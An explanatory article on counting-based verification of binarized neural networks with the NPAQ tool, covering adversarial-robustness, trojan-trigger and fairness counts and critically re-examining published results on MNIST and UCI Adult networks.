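# Counting-based estimates of robustness, trojan success and fairness in binarized neural networks

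## Counting the inputs on which a binarized network misbehaves

A binarized neural network (BNN) has weights and activations that take only the values +1 and −1. Each neuron adds up its inputs, some with their signs flipped, and outputs +1 if the sum reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara et al., 2016) presented a method for training such networks that came close to the best accuracy of the day on three standard image datasets. Single-bit weights and activations take little memory, and a processor can replace most of the arithmetic with bitwise operations, so BNNs suit small embedded devices.

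The same restriction makes BNNs easier to reason about than other networks. If every signal is one bit, the network is a function of true/false variables, and computer scientists have spent decades building programs that handle such functions. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) gave the first exact translation of a deep network into a Boolean formula, which combines true/false variables using AND, OR and NOT. They then ran SAT solvers on the formula. A SAT solver either finds values for the variables that make the formula true (a solution) or proves that none exist.

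Yes/no verification asks whether any input that satisfies one condition makes a given network produce an output that satisfies another. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this general form. The output condition usually describes a failure. For instance, one can take a picture of a 7 that the network labels correctly and ask whether changing at most two pixels can change the label. The number of pixels in which two black-and-white pictures differ is their Hamming distance, and a nearby picture that the network puts in a different class from the reference label is an adversarial input.

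Quantitative verification counts the inputs on which a network misbehaves. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) presented a tool for this, NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier), and used it to estimate how many small changes to an image alter its label, how often a planted trigger pattern produces the class an attacker wants, and how often an income prediction changes with sex, race or marital status. They argue for counting because training is random and designers claim only that a network is right most of the time, so finding one failure is unsurprising. The survey *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) likewise contrasts ordinary verification, which requires a program to be correct on all inputs, with neural networks, where a few counterexamples seem acceptable.

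There is some evidence that a yes/no verifier's answer often adds little information. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 960 robustness formulae from the NPAQ work and found that 125 had no solution. On the other 835, a yes/no verifier returns the same answer whether the network errs on one nearby image or on most of them. The argument for counting is strongest for inputs that turn up by chance. An attacker who searches for a failure needs only one, so a proof that none exists is more useful against an attacker than any small count.

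### From a neuron to a constraint on bits

To count failures one first has to write the network down as a formula, and the work starts with a single neuron.

Take a neuron with n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ, all of them +1 or −1. It computes the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and adds a learned constant b. A step called batch normalization then subtracts a constant μ, divides by σ, multiplies by α and adds γ. If the result is at least 0 the neuron outputs +1. These constants are ordinary real numbers, so a BNN is not binary all the way through, but their only joint effect is to move the threshold. When α is positive, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when

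w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ C, where C = μ − b − γσ/α.

Each product on the left is +1 if the input has the same sign as its weight and −1 otherwise. If m of the n inputs agree with their weights, the sum is m − (n − m) = 2m − n. So the neuron outputs +1 exactly when m ≥ (n + C)/2, and since m is a whole number, we can round the right-hand side up to a whole number c. If we write each input as a bit, 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, an input with weight +1 agrees when its bit is 1, and an input with weight −1 agrees when its bit is 0. After we negate the bits of the inputs with weight −1, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least c of the n bits are 1. This condition is called a cardinality constraint.

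Baluta and colleagues give the example of a neuron with three inputs, all weights +1, b = −2.0, μ = −0.37, σ = 1.0, α = 0.8 and γ = 2.0. Then C = −0.37 + 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.87, and (3 − 0.87)/2 = 1.065, which rounds up to 2. The neuron therefore tests whether at least two of its three input bits are 1.

The last layer produces a score for each class and picks the highest. NPAQ encodes this by comparing every pair of scores, and each comparison again reduces to a constraint on how many bits are 1. The whole network then becomes a conjunction in which each neuron has a variable that is true if and only if the neuron's constraint holds.

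The property is also encoded as a formula. For robustness, it requires that at most k input bits differ from the reference image, which is a cardinality constraint, and that the output differ from the reference label. For a planted trigger, it fixes certain pixels and requires the attacker's class as the output. For fairness, the formula contains two copies of the network, one for each of two records that differ only in the sensitive attribute. The network and the property are joined with AND, so the solutions of the combined formula are exactly the inputs to be counted.

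Translating constraints into a form that a SAT solver accepts can change the number of solutions. SAT solvers take formulae in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of many short ORs, and a compact translation into CNF needs extra variables. NPAQ turns each constraint into a small sorting circuit that moves the 1s to the front, so the c-th output is 1 exactly when at least c of the inputs are 1. For example, the constraint "x₁ and x₃ are both 1" has one solution. Its circuit has two outputs, and the clauses leave one of them free to be 0 or 1, so the translated formula has two solutions. This doesn't matter to a solver that only checks whether a solution exists, but a counter that included both would report double the true number, and with thousands of constraints the error could compound. NPAQ therefore counts only distinct settings of the input bits, which is called projected counting.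 Baluta and colleagues prove that this count equals the number of inputs sought, and that joining the translated pieces with AND keeps it correct.

### A network with three inputs

The NPAQ paper has an example small enough to check by hand. A network f takes three bits x₁, x₂, x₃ and has five hidden neurons (¬ marks a negated bit):

- v₁ is 1 if and only if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2
- v₂ is 1 if and only if x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
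- v₃ is 1 if and only if ¬x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- v₄ is 1 if and only if x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 1
- v₅ is 1 if and only if ¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

The output y is 1 when all five hidden neurons are 1, and 0 otherwise. The neuron v₁ is the one with the decimals above. (In the preprint Baluta and colleagues print v₅ in two versions; this is the one that agrees with their truth table.)

An attacker wants to plant a trojan. The trigger, a fixed pattern that the attacker will put into inputs, is x₃ = 1. The target class, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present, is y = 0. The attacker tries two modifications. One, f₁, cuts every connection into v₂, v₃ and v₄ and leaves those neurons permanently at 1. The other, f₂, cuts a single connection, from x₂ to v₁, so that v₁ now requires x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2. (A cut connection is a weight of 0, which a strict BNN does not allow. The example takes the liberty.)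 Four inputs carry the trigger:

| x₁ x₂ x₃ | f | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triggered inputs in class 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The attack f₁ changes nine connections but achieves nothing, because any input that satisfies v₁ also satisfies v₂, v₃ and v₄. The attack f₂ changes one connection and doubles the number of triggered inputs that are classified as the target class. A yes/no verifier that checks whether any triggered input is classified as 0 returns "yes" for all three networks, including the original. Counting distinguishes the successful attack from the failed one, since the count is 1 out of 4 for both the original network and f₁, and 2 out of 4 for f₂.

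The NPAQ paper divides the count by the number of inputs in the region under study and reports this share, PS, as a percentage. Here PS rises from 25% to 50%.

### How to count solutions nobody could list

With 100 input bits, the table is too large to write out. Exact counting without the table is also hard, at least in the worst case. A BNN can compute OR as "at least 1 of these bits" and AND as "all of these bits", so a small BNN can express any CNF formula. Baluta and colleagues use this to prove that counting over BNNs is as hard as counting the solutions of arbitrary formulae. *BDD4BNN* (2021) computes exact counts for some networks using binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent a Boolean function and make it possible to count its solutions. NPAQ estimates the count instead.

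It gets the estimate from ApproxMC, a counter that Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi introduced in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013). ApproxMC counts a small random portion of the solutions and scales up. To select that portion, it adds random parity constraints, also known as XOR constraints. Each one requires the number of 1s in a random subset of the input bits to be odd or even, as decided by a coin toss, which keeps roughly half of the solutions. Together, m constraints divide the solutions into 2ᵐ cells of roughly equal size and pick out one. ApproxMC looks for an m at which the chosen cell is small enough for a SAT solver to list all its solutions, then multiplies their number by 2ᵐ. For example, if a formula has a million solutions, 14 constraints make 16,384 cells with about 61 solutions each. If the chosen cell holds 58, the estimate is 58 × 16,384 = 950,272. Because a single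 cell may hold unusually many or few solutions, ApproxMC repeats the procedure with fresh constraints and returns the median.

The estimate comes with a guarantee that has two dials, a tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ. If the true count is N and the reported count is r, then

N/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)N with probability at least 1 − δ.

NPAQ's defaults are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so the reported count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. The tolerance ε determines how many solutions a cell may hold. Calculated as in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the limit is about 72 at ε = 0.8 and about 1,300 at ε = 0.1. If a formula has fewer solutions than the limit, its count is exact, even when it is zero.

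A factor of 1.8 is loose enough that the reported counts for two networks can be in the wrong order. If the reported counts are 1,000 and 2,000, the true counts could be 1,800 and 1,112, and both reports would still be within the bound. The guarantee alone establishes which true count is larger only when one reported count is more than 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 times the other. The 80% probability also applies to each formula separately, so around 200 of 1,000 counts could fall outside the factor without violating the guarantee.

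In practice the estimates seem to be much more accurate than the bound guarantees. Baluta and colleagues reran three fairness formulae for one network with ε at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The natural logarithm of the count differed by at most 0.1 between settings, a factor of about 1.1 in the count, while the tightest tolerance took about 16 times as long as the loosest. Tightening δ from 0.2 to 0.01 at ε = 0.1 also increased the running time, from 3.1 hours to 14.7 for one formula and past the 24-hour limit for another. Three formulae on one small network are only weak evidence that the bound is pessimistic in general.

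The guarantee is a theorem about an algorithm, and the program that runs it may have bugs. Tan and colleagues checked the theorem with a proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a proof, and confirmed it apart from minor flaws in the original analysis. In the code, they found a bug in how the underlying SAT solver handled parity constraints, a slight bias in the random bits, and random seeds that could send the program into an infinite loop. No user had reported any of these. The parity bug dated from a 2019 redesign called BIRD, which came with ApproxMC3, the version that NPAQ calls. NPAQ's counts aren't necessarily wrong, but an independent recount would be worthwhile.

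### Every input weighs the same

A count weights all inputs in the region equally, so the share is the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random from the region has the property. How useful this probability is for judging a network in use depends on the region.

For robustness, the region is the set of images within a few pixel flips of a real handwritten digit, and most of these still look like the digit. For trojans, it is all 2⁹⁶ possible black-and-white images that contain the trigger, nearly all of which look like static. For fairness, it is every combination of valid attribute codes, and the constraints allow a record that lists someone as both a husband and never married. The count weights all these inputs equally, so a trojan share of 10% means 10% of all images with the trigger. The share among images that a camera or scanner would actually produce could be far higher or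 lower. Baluta and colleagues point out that weighted counting, in which the user assigns a probability to each input, would remove the assumption that all inputs are equally likely, but they leave it to future work.

The regions also differ greatly in size. The largest robustness region, the images that differ from a 10 × 10 picture in exactly five pixels, has 75,287,520 members. Baluta and colleagues describe such regions as too large to check one by one, which seems too strong because a computer can run a network this small on seventy-five million images. Checking all 2⁹⁶ triggered images or 2⁶⁶ income records is not feasible.

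### The networks, the data and the time limit

All of NPAQ's results come from one test bed. It uses four network shapes, numbered ARCH1 to ARCH4 in the paper:

- ARCH1: one hidden layer of 100 neurons
- ARCH2: two hidden layers, of 50 and 20
- ARCH3: two hidden layers, of 100 and 50
- ARCH4: three hidden layers, of 200, 100 and 100

The image networks have between 6,560 and 53,010 parameters and the income networks between 4,692 and 45,402, which was small even in 2019.

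The images come from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes. Baluta and colleagues shrank each image from 28 × 28 grey pixels to 10 × 10 black-and-white ones, so each input is 100 bits. The income data is the UCI Adult set, which has 48,842 census records with 14 attributes each. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They grouped the values of the numerical attributes into categories and encoded each attribute in the fewest bits that could represent its categories, using 66 bits in all. Race, for example, has five categories and takes three bits, so three of the eight possible codes are meaningless. Extra constraints exclude such codes from the count.

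Counting snapshots taken at different stages of training, there were 84 trained networks. Combined with the properties, they gave 1,056 formulae:

| Question | How the formulae arise | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of plain networks | 4 networks × 30 test images × 4 perturbation sizes | 480 |
| Robustness after adversarial training | 4 architectures × 2 training methods × 2 snapshots × 30 images | 480 |
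| Trojan success | 4 architectures × 5 target classes × 3 snapshots | 60 |
| Fairness | 4 networks × 3 attributes × 3 outcomes | 36 |

NPAQ had one processor core, 4 GB of memory and 24 hours for each formula. It solved 1,025 of the 1,056 formulae (97.1%), finishing 93.2% of the full set within 12 hours. Writing a network as a formula took at most a minute, so nearly all the time went on counting. The running time depended on the network's depth but little on the size of the count. Of the 31 formulae that ran out of time, 27 belonged to ARCH4, and 26 were robustness questions about plain networks. The missing results are therefore not random, and the averages for the largest network at the larger perturbations use fewer than 30 images.

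Part of the difficulty came from translating every "at least c of these bits" constraint into clauses, which produced formulae with up to 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses for networks with a few hundred neurons. Yang and colleagues kept each neuron as a single constraint and modified the solver to handle it directly. On the 960 robustness formulae, with the same ε and δ, they obtained counts for 86% of their counting queries within 5,000 seconds, each with a certificate checked by a separate program. A pipeline that used the clause translation obtained counts for 4% under the same conditions. The *NPAQ* project page has the trained networks, the formulae and the 30 test images.

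## Misclassified images within five pixel flips of a test digit

Baluta and colleagues began with the number of adversarial inputs around a test digit. The property they wrote for this, P1, puts two conditions on a candidate picture. Call the original test image x_b, its reference label y_b, the candidate x, and the network's output for the candidate y. Then x satisfies P1 when

(x_b[1] ⊕ x[1]) + … + (x_b[100] ⊕ x[100]) ≤ k and y ≠ y_b.

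The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, so the sum is the Hamming distance between the two pictures. The perturbation size k is the largest number of flips allowed.

Baluta and colleagues drew only 30 test images at random, used one network of each shape with no special defence against adversarial inputs, and set k to 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives the 480 formulae on plain networks. They published the counts only as averages over the images.

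### From a count to a share

A count means little until one knows how many pictures it is out of. There is 1 way to flip none of 100 pixels, there are 100 ways to flip one and 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 ways to flip two, so 5,051 pictures lie within two flips of any image. The regions grow quickly after that:

| Flips | Pictures in the region |
|---|---|
| at most 2 | 5,051 |
| exactly 3 | 161,700 |
| exactly 4 | 3,921,225 |
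| exactly 5 | 75,287,520 |

Each of the 30 images has 5,051 inputs within two flips of it. For ARCH1, NPAQ found that an average of 561 of these, or 11.1%, were adversarial.

P1 allows up to k flips, and Baluta and colleagues describe the results in the same way, but their shares for k = 3, 4 and 5 can be reproduced only if the region contains just the images with exactly k flips. For ARCH1 at k = 3, 26,631 / 161,700 gives the published 16.47%, while dividing by all 166,751 images within three flips would give 15.97%. Either the formulae required exactly k flips, or they allowed up to k and the division used a region that was slightly too small. In the second case, the correct shares are lower than the published ones by at most about a twentieth of their value, which is too little to affect anything below.

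These are the published averages, with the share in brackets. Accuracy is the percentage of the test set that the network labels correctly.

| Network | Accuracy | At most 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1 (100) | 76% | 561 (11.10%) | 26,631 (16.47%) | 685,415 (17.48%) | 16,765,457 (22.27%) |
| ARCH2 (50, 20) | 79% | 789 (15.63%) | 35,156 (21.74%) | 928,964 (23.69%) | 21,011,934 (27.91%) |
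| ARCH3 (100, 50) | 80% | 518 (10.25%) | 24,015 (14.85%) | 638,530 (16.28%) | 18,096,758 (24.04%), 4 timeouts |
| ARCH4 (200, 100, 100) | 88% | 664 (13.15%) | 25,917 (16.03%), 1 timeout | 830,129 (21.17%), 4 timeouts | 29,138,314 (38.70%), 17 timeouts |

The counts rise steeply from left to right, mostly because the regions grow. ARCH1 has about 30,000 times as many adversarial inputs at five flips as within two, but the region is about 15,000 times as large, so the share of inputs that are adversarial only doubles. For ARCH3, that share rises from 10.25% to 24.04%.

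Baluta and colleagues remark that the number of adversarial inputs increases with k, as expected. If each region contains the one before it, the number cannot fall, because every picture within two flips is also within three. The share of inputs that are adversarial can still fall, as it does for one network in *BDD4BNN*, where the exact share drops from 39.01% within three flips to 36.73% within four. The steady rise in the share in all four rows of the table therefore gives some information about these networks, although timeouts affect the last two rows.

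Five flips is also a large change to a 10 × 10 image, where a pen stroke may be only one or two pixels wide. Some of the 75 million images presumably no longer look like the original digit, and it is harsh to count the network's answers on those as errors.

### The same images under a yes/no verifier

A yes/no verifier run on the same 480 formulae would determine whether an adversarial input exists for each one. The answer would probably be "yes" for most of them, as it was for 835 of the 960 robustness formulae that Yang and colleagues re-examined. Those 960 include these 480, but Yang and colleagues don't break the 835 down by network.

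Such answers are still useful when added up over images. The fraction of test images with no adversarial input within two flips is a sensible robustness score, and it takes less computation than the share of nearby images that are misclassified. The solver that Yang and colleagues built decided all 960 formulae within 75 seconds each, while their fastest counter left 92 unfinished after 5,000 seconds each.

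Averaged over the 30 images, 16.47% of three-pixel changes, or about one in six, make ARCH1 misclassify the image. An attacker can find an adversarial input for an image with a share like that by guessing at random a handful of times. If only one of the 161,700 possible changes is adversarial, a random guess will almost never find it.

*BDD4BNN* tests an image of a 0 and an image of a 3 on a network with the same shape as ARCH1. Each has at least one adversarial input within two flips, so a verifier asked whether one exists returns "yes" for both. However, at most 3% of the images within four flips of the 0 are adversarial, while more than 3% of those within one flip of the 3 are.

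Baluta and colleagues also used the shares of misclassified images to compare the four networks. If each network had an adversarial input near 25 of the 30 images, a verifier's answers couldn't distinguish them, but their shares might still range from 5% to 40%.

### Two comparisons between networks

They conclude that ARCH1, despite its lower accuracy, has fewer adversarial inputs than the other three networks "for k <= 5", and that ARCH4 has both the highest accuracy and the most adversarial inputs. These results suggest a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

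The table's individual columns don't support this. ARCH3 has fewer adversarial inputs than ARCH1 within two flips (518 against 561), at three (24,015 against 26,631) and at four (638,530 against 685,415). ARCH4 also has fewer than ARCH1 at three flips. ARCH1 has the fewest and ARCH4 the most only at five flips, where NPAQ ran out of time on 17 of ARCH4's 30 images. ARCH2 has the most in the other three columns.

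Perhaps "k <= 5" refers to the total number of adversarial inputs within five flips, in which case both statements are correct. Adding up each row gives about 17.5 million for ARCH1, 18.8 million for ARCH3, 22.0 million for ARCH2 and 30.0 million for ARCH4, which is the order that Baluta and colleagues describe. But the five-flip column makes up more than 95% of each total because that region is so much larger than the others. Both conclusions would then depend on the column with the most missing data.

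Without that column, the table gives little reason to think that accuracy and robustness trade off. ARCH2 has the largest share of misclassified images throughout and ARCH3 the smallest, and their accuracies differ by one percentage point. ARCH2 has the narrowest layers and the fewest parameters, so its size may matter more than its accuracy. It's hard to be sure with one trained network per shape, since a second training run could produce a different order. Counts with a tolerance factor of 1.8 may also be too imprecise to rank the networks at all, and the same problem comes up with the adversarially trained networks.

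Thirty images is also a small sample. NPAQ's guarantee applies to the count for each image and doesn't ensure that these 30 images are typical of the 10,000 in the test set. In the worst case, a few images have shares near 100% and the rest have shares near 0%. A mean share of 11% would then have a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst networks within two flips (10.25% to 15.63%). The comparison between the four networks should be more precise than that because they were all tested on the same 30 images, but calculating how much more precise would require the counts for individual images.

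### Averages over the images that finished

Of the 26 timeouts among these formulae, 4 were for ARCH3 and 22 for ARCH4. Baluta and colleagues don't say how they handled the timeouts, but presumably each average covers only the images whose formulae didn't time out.

If so, the 38.70% for ARCH4 at five flips is an average over 13 images, while its 13.15% within two flips is an average over all 30. The increase therefore reflects both the extra flips and the loss of 17 images. If the 17 missing images differ from the 13 that finished, the five-flip average is biased, and a tighter tolerance in the counter would not correct it.

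The average over all 30 images could be anywhere from 16.8% (13 × 38.70 / 30), if all 17 missing images had a share of 0%, to 73.4%, if they all had a share of 100%. ARCH1's average is 22.27% with every image counted, so the data do not establish which of the two networks has more adversarial inputs at five flips. The same is true of the comparison between ARCH1 and ARCH3, whose average could be anywhere from 20.8% to 34.2%. ARCH1 has the lowest reported average only in this column, and the missing images could change that.

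The missing images matter less at four flips, where the average for ARCH4 must lie between 18.3% and 31.7%. If the estimated counts are accurate, ARCH4 has more adversarial inputs than ARCH1 (17.48%) and ARCH3 (16.28%), but it could have more or fewer than ARCH2 (23.69%).

The true value probably lies somewhere in the middle of these extreme bounds. Across all 1,056 formulae, solving time depended little on the size of the count. If that also held within a single network, the 13 images whose counts finished would be a fair sample of the 30.

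The 38.70% figure may be too high, because images with small shares may have timed out more often than images with large ones. Going from four flips to five, the share rises by 4.8 percentage points for ARCH1 and 4.2 for ARCH2, neither of which had any timeouts. It rises by 7.8 points for ARCH3, which had 4 timeouts, and by 17.5 points for ARCH4, which had 17. Selective timeouts would explain this pattern, but deeper networks could also get worse faster, and four networks are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

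*BDD4BNN* has a clear case of the opposite bias, in a run of NPAQ on ten images with a network that takes full 28 × 28 pictures. Within two flips, NPAQ finished all ten images, and the average share of misclassified images was 3.93%. Within three flips it finished only eight, and the average was 0%, which wrongly suggests that the network became perfectly robust when the attacker could change more pixels. The exact counts, which covered all ten images, explain the drop. For eight of the digits, all but the 1 and the 5, the network has no adversarial input even within six flips. NPAQ ran out of time on the 1 and the 5, so its average included only images with no adversarial inputs.

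This direction makes sense because the solver can stop once it proves that a formula has no solutions, but needs repeated calls when there are many. An image with no adversarial inputs should therefore be less likely to time out than one with thousands, although this doesn't determine how the likelihood varies among images that all have many.

A fairer comparison would use only the images that NPAQ finished for all four networks, or would report the range of results possible given the missing images. Running the networks directly on every picture in these regions would avoid the timeouts.

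### Which label counts as correct

P1 compares the network's output with the reference label y_b. Two natural choices for y_b are the true label of the original image and the label the network predicts for that image before any pixel flips. These are the same when the network classifies the original correctly. When it doesn't, one choice can give a misclassified share near 0% and the other a share near 100%.

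If the network labels a picture of a 4 as a 9, it will probably also label most pictures one or two flips away as 9. When the reference is the true label, all of these pictures are adversarial inputs, as is the unflipped original, and the adversarial share is close to 100%. When the reference is the predicted label, only pictures whose flips changed the network's answer count, so the share is close to 0%. The network may now correctly label some of those pictures as a 4, and P1 would count each of these corrections as a failure.

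Misclassification can reasonably be defined against either the true label or the network's predicted label for the test digit. With the true label, the share of misclassified images is the network's error rate in the neighbourhood of the digit, so it includes the ordinary mistakes already counted in test accuracy. Using the predicted label instead measures how easily the network's answer changes, whether or not that answer was right.

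For networks this inaccurate, the difference between using the predicted label and the true label could be large. ARCH1 mislabels 24% of the test set, so one would expect about 7 of the 30 images to be misclassified before any pixels are flipped. Suppose, hypothetically, that the network's answer changes for 5% of the pictures around every image, and that it stays wrong for the other 95% around those 7 images. The average share of pictures counted as misclassified is then 5% with the predicted label and (7 × 95 + 23 × 5) / 30 = 26% with the true label.

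In *BDD4BNN* the reference is the true label, and its results show the effect. For each of four networks it lists which of the ten test images the network gets wrong before any flips:

| Network in *BDD4BNN* (inputs, then neurons per hidden layer) | Images wrong before any flips | Average share within 2 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs; 100 | 4 of 10 | 35.76% |
| 100 inputs; 50, 20 | 6 of 10 | 44.76% |
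| 100 inputs; 100, 50 | 3 of 10 | 27.84% |
| 784 inputs; 30, 50, 50, 50 | 1 of 10 | 9.34% |

The average share follows the number of test images misclassified before any flips fairly closely, so much of it probably reflects plain misclassification rather than sensitivity to flipped pixels. The first three networks have the same shapes as ARCH1, ARCH2 and ARCH3, yet their shares are about three times as high as those Baluta and colleagues published. The label may be one reason, but the networks were also trained separately and tested on different images.

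Baluta and colleagues don't make clear whether they used the true label or the network's predicted label. They define an adversarial example as an input that a small perturbation causes the network to classify differently, which fits the predicted label. Shortly afterwards they describe the count as the number of inputs "misclassified by the net", which fits the true label. They list y_b among the quantities that the user supplies to P1 in the published paper but not in the preprint, and in neither do they specify where it comes from. On the *NPAQ* project page they define adversarial examples only for test inputs that the network classifies correctly, where the two labels agree, but they don't mention removing misclassified images from the sample.

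The instructions for running the tool don't settle the question. In the README for their code, Baluta, Shen and colleagues explain how to run a robustness query on a random or user-supplied image, but they don't mention a label. *NPAQ Benchmarks* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2020) explains that each formula's file name gives the network, the perturbation size and the image number, and it doesn't mention the label either.

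The question is probably not moot, because ARCH1 is likely to have mislabelled at least one of the 30 images. At 76% accuracy, its chance of labelling 30 random test images correctly is about 1 in 3,800. To get 30 correctly labelled images, Baluta and colleagues would have had to filter them, but they describe the images as randomly sampled.

The published shares weakly suggest that the reference was the predicted label, or that the images were filtered. If the reference were the true label and about 7 of the 30 images started out wrong, ARCH1's share within two flips should be around 20%, but the published figure is 11.10%. That figure would fit the true label if only about 3 of the images started out wrong, and a random sample contains 3 or fewer such images about 5% of the time. The evidence is weaker for the other networks, and there is none for ARCH4, which mislabels 12% of the test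 set and has a share of 13.15%, about what the true label would produce.

The region for two flips includes the original image, so one can use an image that a network gets wrong to test whether the reference is the true label or the predicted label. The test is to set the input bits of the published two-flip formula to that image and check whether the formula is satisfiable. If it is, the reference is the true label, and part of every difference between the networks in the table is a difference in ordinary accuracy. If it isn't, the reference is the predicted label, and a network that always labels an image and its neighbours with the same wrong digit gets a share of 0%, the best possible score.

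## Comparing networks before and after adversarial training

Researchers can also use counting to test a defence, by comparing the estimated number of adversarial inputs a network has before and after the defence is applied. Baluta and colleagues did this for adversarial training, which trains a network on both adversarial and ordinary images so that it learns to label both correctly. They wanted to check a surprising earlier finding from *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) that a BNN with ordinary training could withstand an attack better than one with adversarial training.

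### Two ways to train on adversarial images

Both of the defences that Baluta and colleagues tried use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to make adversarial images. FGSM computes the gradient of the network's training error with respect to each pixel, which gives the direction in which a small change to that pixel increases the error. It then moves every pixel a fixed distance ε in that direction:

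x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the error, θ stands for the network's weights and y is the label. (This ε has nothing to do with the counter's tolerance.) A black-and-white pixel can't move by a small amount, so Baluta and colleagues limited the method to at most two pixel flips. They don't explain how they picked the pixels, but presumably they flipped those with the largest gradients.

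The defences differ in when FGSM runs. The fixed-set defence (defence 1 in the paper) runs it once on the training set, then retrains the plain network on the training set and the adversarial images together. The fresh-image defence (defence 2) runs it throughout retraining and replaces half of each batch (the images processed between weight updates) with the resulting adversarial images. One would expect the fresh images to work better, because they are generated against the network as its weights change, while the fixed set is generated against the network before retraining.

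Baluta and colleagues saved each network after one epoch of retraining (one pass through the training data) and again after five. That gave 16 hardened networks to set against the four plain ones. NPAQ then estimated how many of the 5,051 pictures within two flips were adversarial, using property P1 and the same 30 test images as before. These are the average counts, with test accuracy in brackets:

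| Network | Plain | Fixed set, epoch 1 | Fixed set, epoch 5 | Fresh images, epoch 1 | Fresh images, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1 | 561 (76%) | 942 (82%) | 776 (84%) | 615 (83%) | 960 (82%) |
| ARCH2 | 789 (79%) | 1,063 (80%) | 1,249 (77%) | 664 (82%) | 932 (79%) |
| ARCH3 | 518 (80%) | 639 (84%) | 431 (85%) | 961 (83%) | 804 (83%) |
| ARCH4 | 664 (88%) | 607 (88%) | 890 (88%) | 549 (89%) | 619 (86%) |

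The plain network had fewer adversarial inputs in 11 of the 16 comparisons. The fixed-set defence beat the plain network in 2 of 8 and the fresh-image defence in 3 of 8, and Baluta and colleagues conclude that there is no significant difference between the two. The column averages were also lowest for the plain networks, at 633, compared with 825 with the fixed set and 763 with fresh images.

The plain network won 11 of the 16 comparisons (4, 3, 3 and 1 in the four rows), which is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin give 11 or more heads about 10% of the time, and these comparisons are not independent. Each row compares four hardened networks with the same plain count, so if NPAQ's 561 for ARCH1 is too low, all four comparisons in that row shift together.

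### What attacks on BNNs had found

Galloway and colleagues worked with larger networks of a different kind: convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, reading full-size grey MNIST digits. They compared a full-precision network, a BNN (with a full-precision first layer) and a "scaled" BNN, which multiplies the signals in its hidden layers by a small learned number. They then ran FGSM on the whole test set and recorded how many images each network still labelled correctly. These are the accuracies for their largest networks, where ε is a fraction of the full range from black to white:

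| Network | ε = 0.1, ordinary training | ε = 0.1, FGSM training | ε = 0.3, ordinary training | ε = 0.3, FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74% | 83% | 17% | 70% |
| BNN | 89% | 79% | 78% | 58% |
| Scaled BNN | 73% | 84% | 16% | 41% |

The BNN with ordinary training did best at both values of ε, and adversarial training made it worse. The same happened at all three network sizes and all three values of ε tested. The paper's explanation is that the adversarial images came too late, in the last 5 of 15 epochs. While a BNN trains, the software keeps a real-valued copy of each weight and uses only its sign. By those last epochs, most of these copies had probably drifted far from zero, so few signs could still change.

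They were also suspicious of the BNN's high robustness scores. In one set of networks, the BNN's final class scores were about four times as large as those of the other two types. The softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities, then gives the top class a probability very close to 1, and the gradient nearly vanishes. Without a useful gradient, FGSM fails even if the network is no more robust. This is called gradient masking. The scaled BNN has smaller class scores, and in the table it has no advantage over the full-precision network.

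A transfer attack, which doesn't use the target's gradients, supports this reading. Galloway and colleagues trained a small real-valued substitute network, used FGSM on it to generate adversarial images, and tested the original networks on them. At ε = 0.3, the plain BNNs labelled 39% to 55% of the images correctly, depending on size, compared with 73% to 79% for the full-precision networks.

The largest plain BNN kept an advantage under the Carlini-Wagner attack, a much stronger method that refines each image over many steps. Nearly all the full-precision networks fell to zero accuracy within 100 steps, while this BNN still had 22% accuracy after 100 steps and 19% after 1,000. The harm from adversarial training also depended on the training method. When trained on images from a 40-step attack, the largest scaled BNN reached 97% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 and 86% at ε = 0.3, better than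 any plain BNN.

Later work cast doubt on the apparent robustness. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, multiplied a BNN's class scores by a well-chosen constant before the softmax. This leaves every prediction unchanged but restores the gradient, and gradient attacks then succeeded almost every time on small colour photographs. The short review in *ARBiBench* (2023) lists studies on both sides, so the question was still open.

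NPAQ's counts don't depend on gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate a network's score, which is an advantage over the attacks of the time. Masking may still have affected the defences. Baluta and colleagues used FGSM to make the training images, and if the BNNs' gradients were poor, many of those images would have been weak attacks. Training on them would have had little effect, which might be why neither defence helped much.

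### Refuting one claim and confirming another

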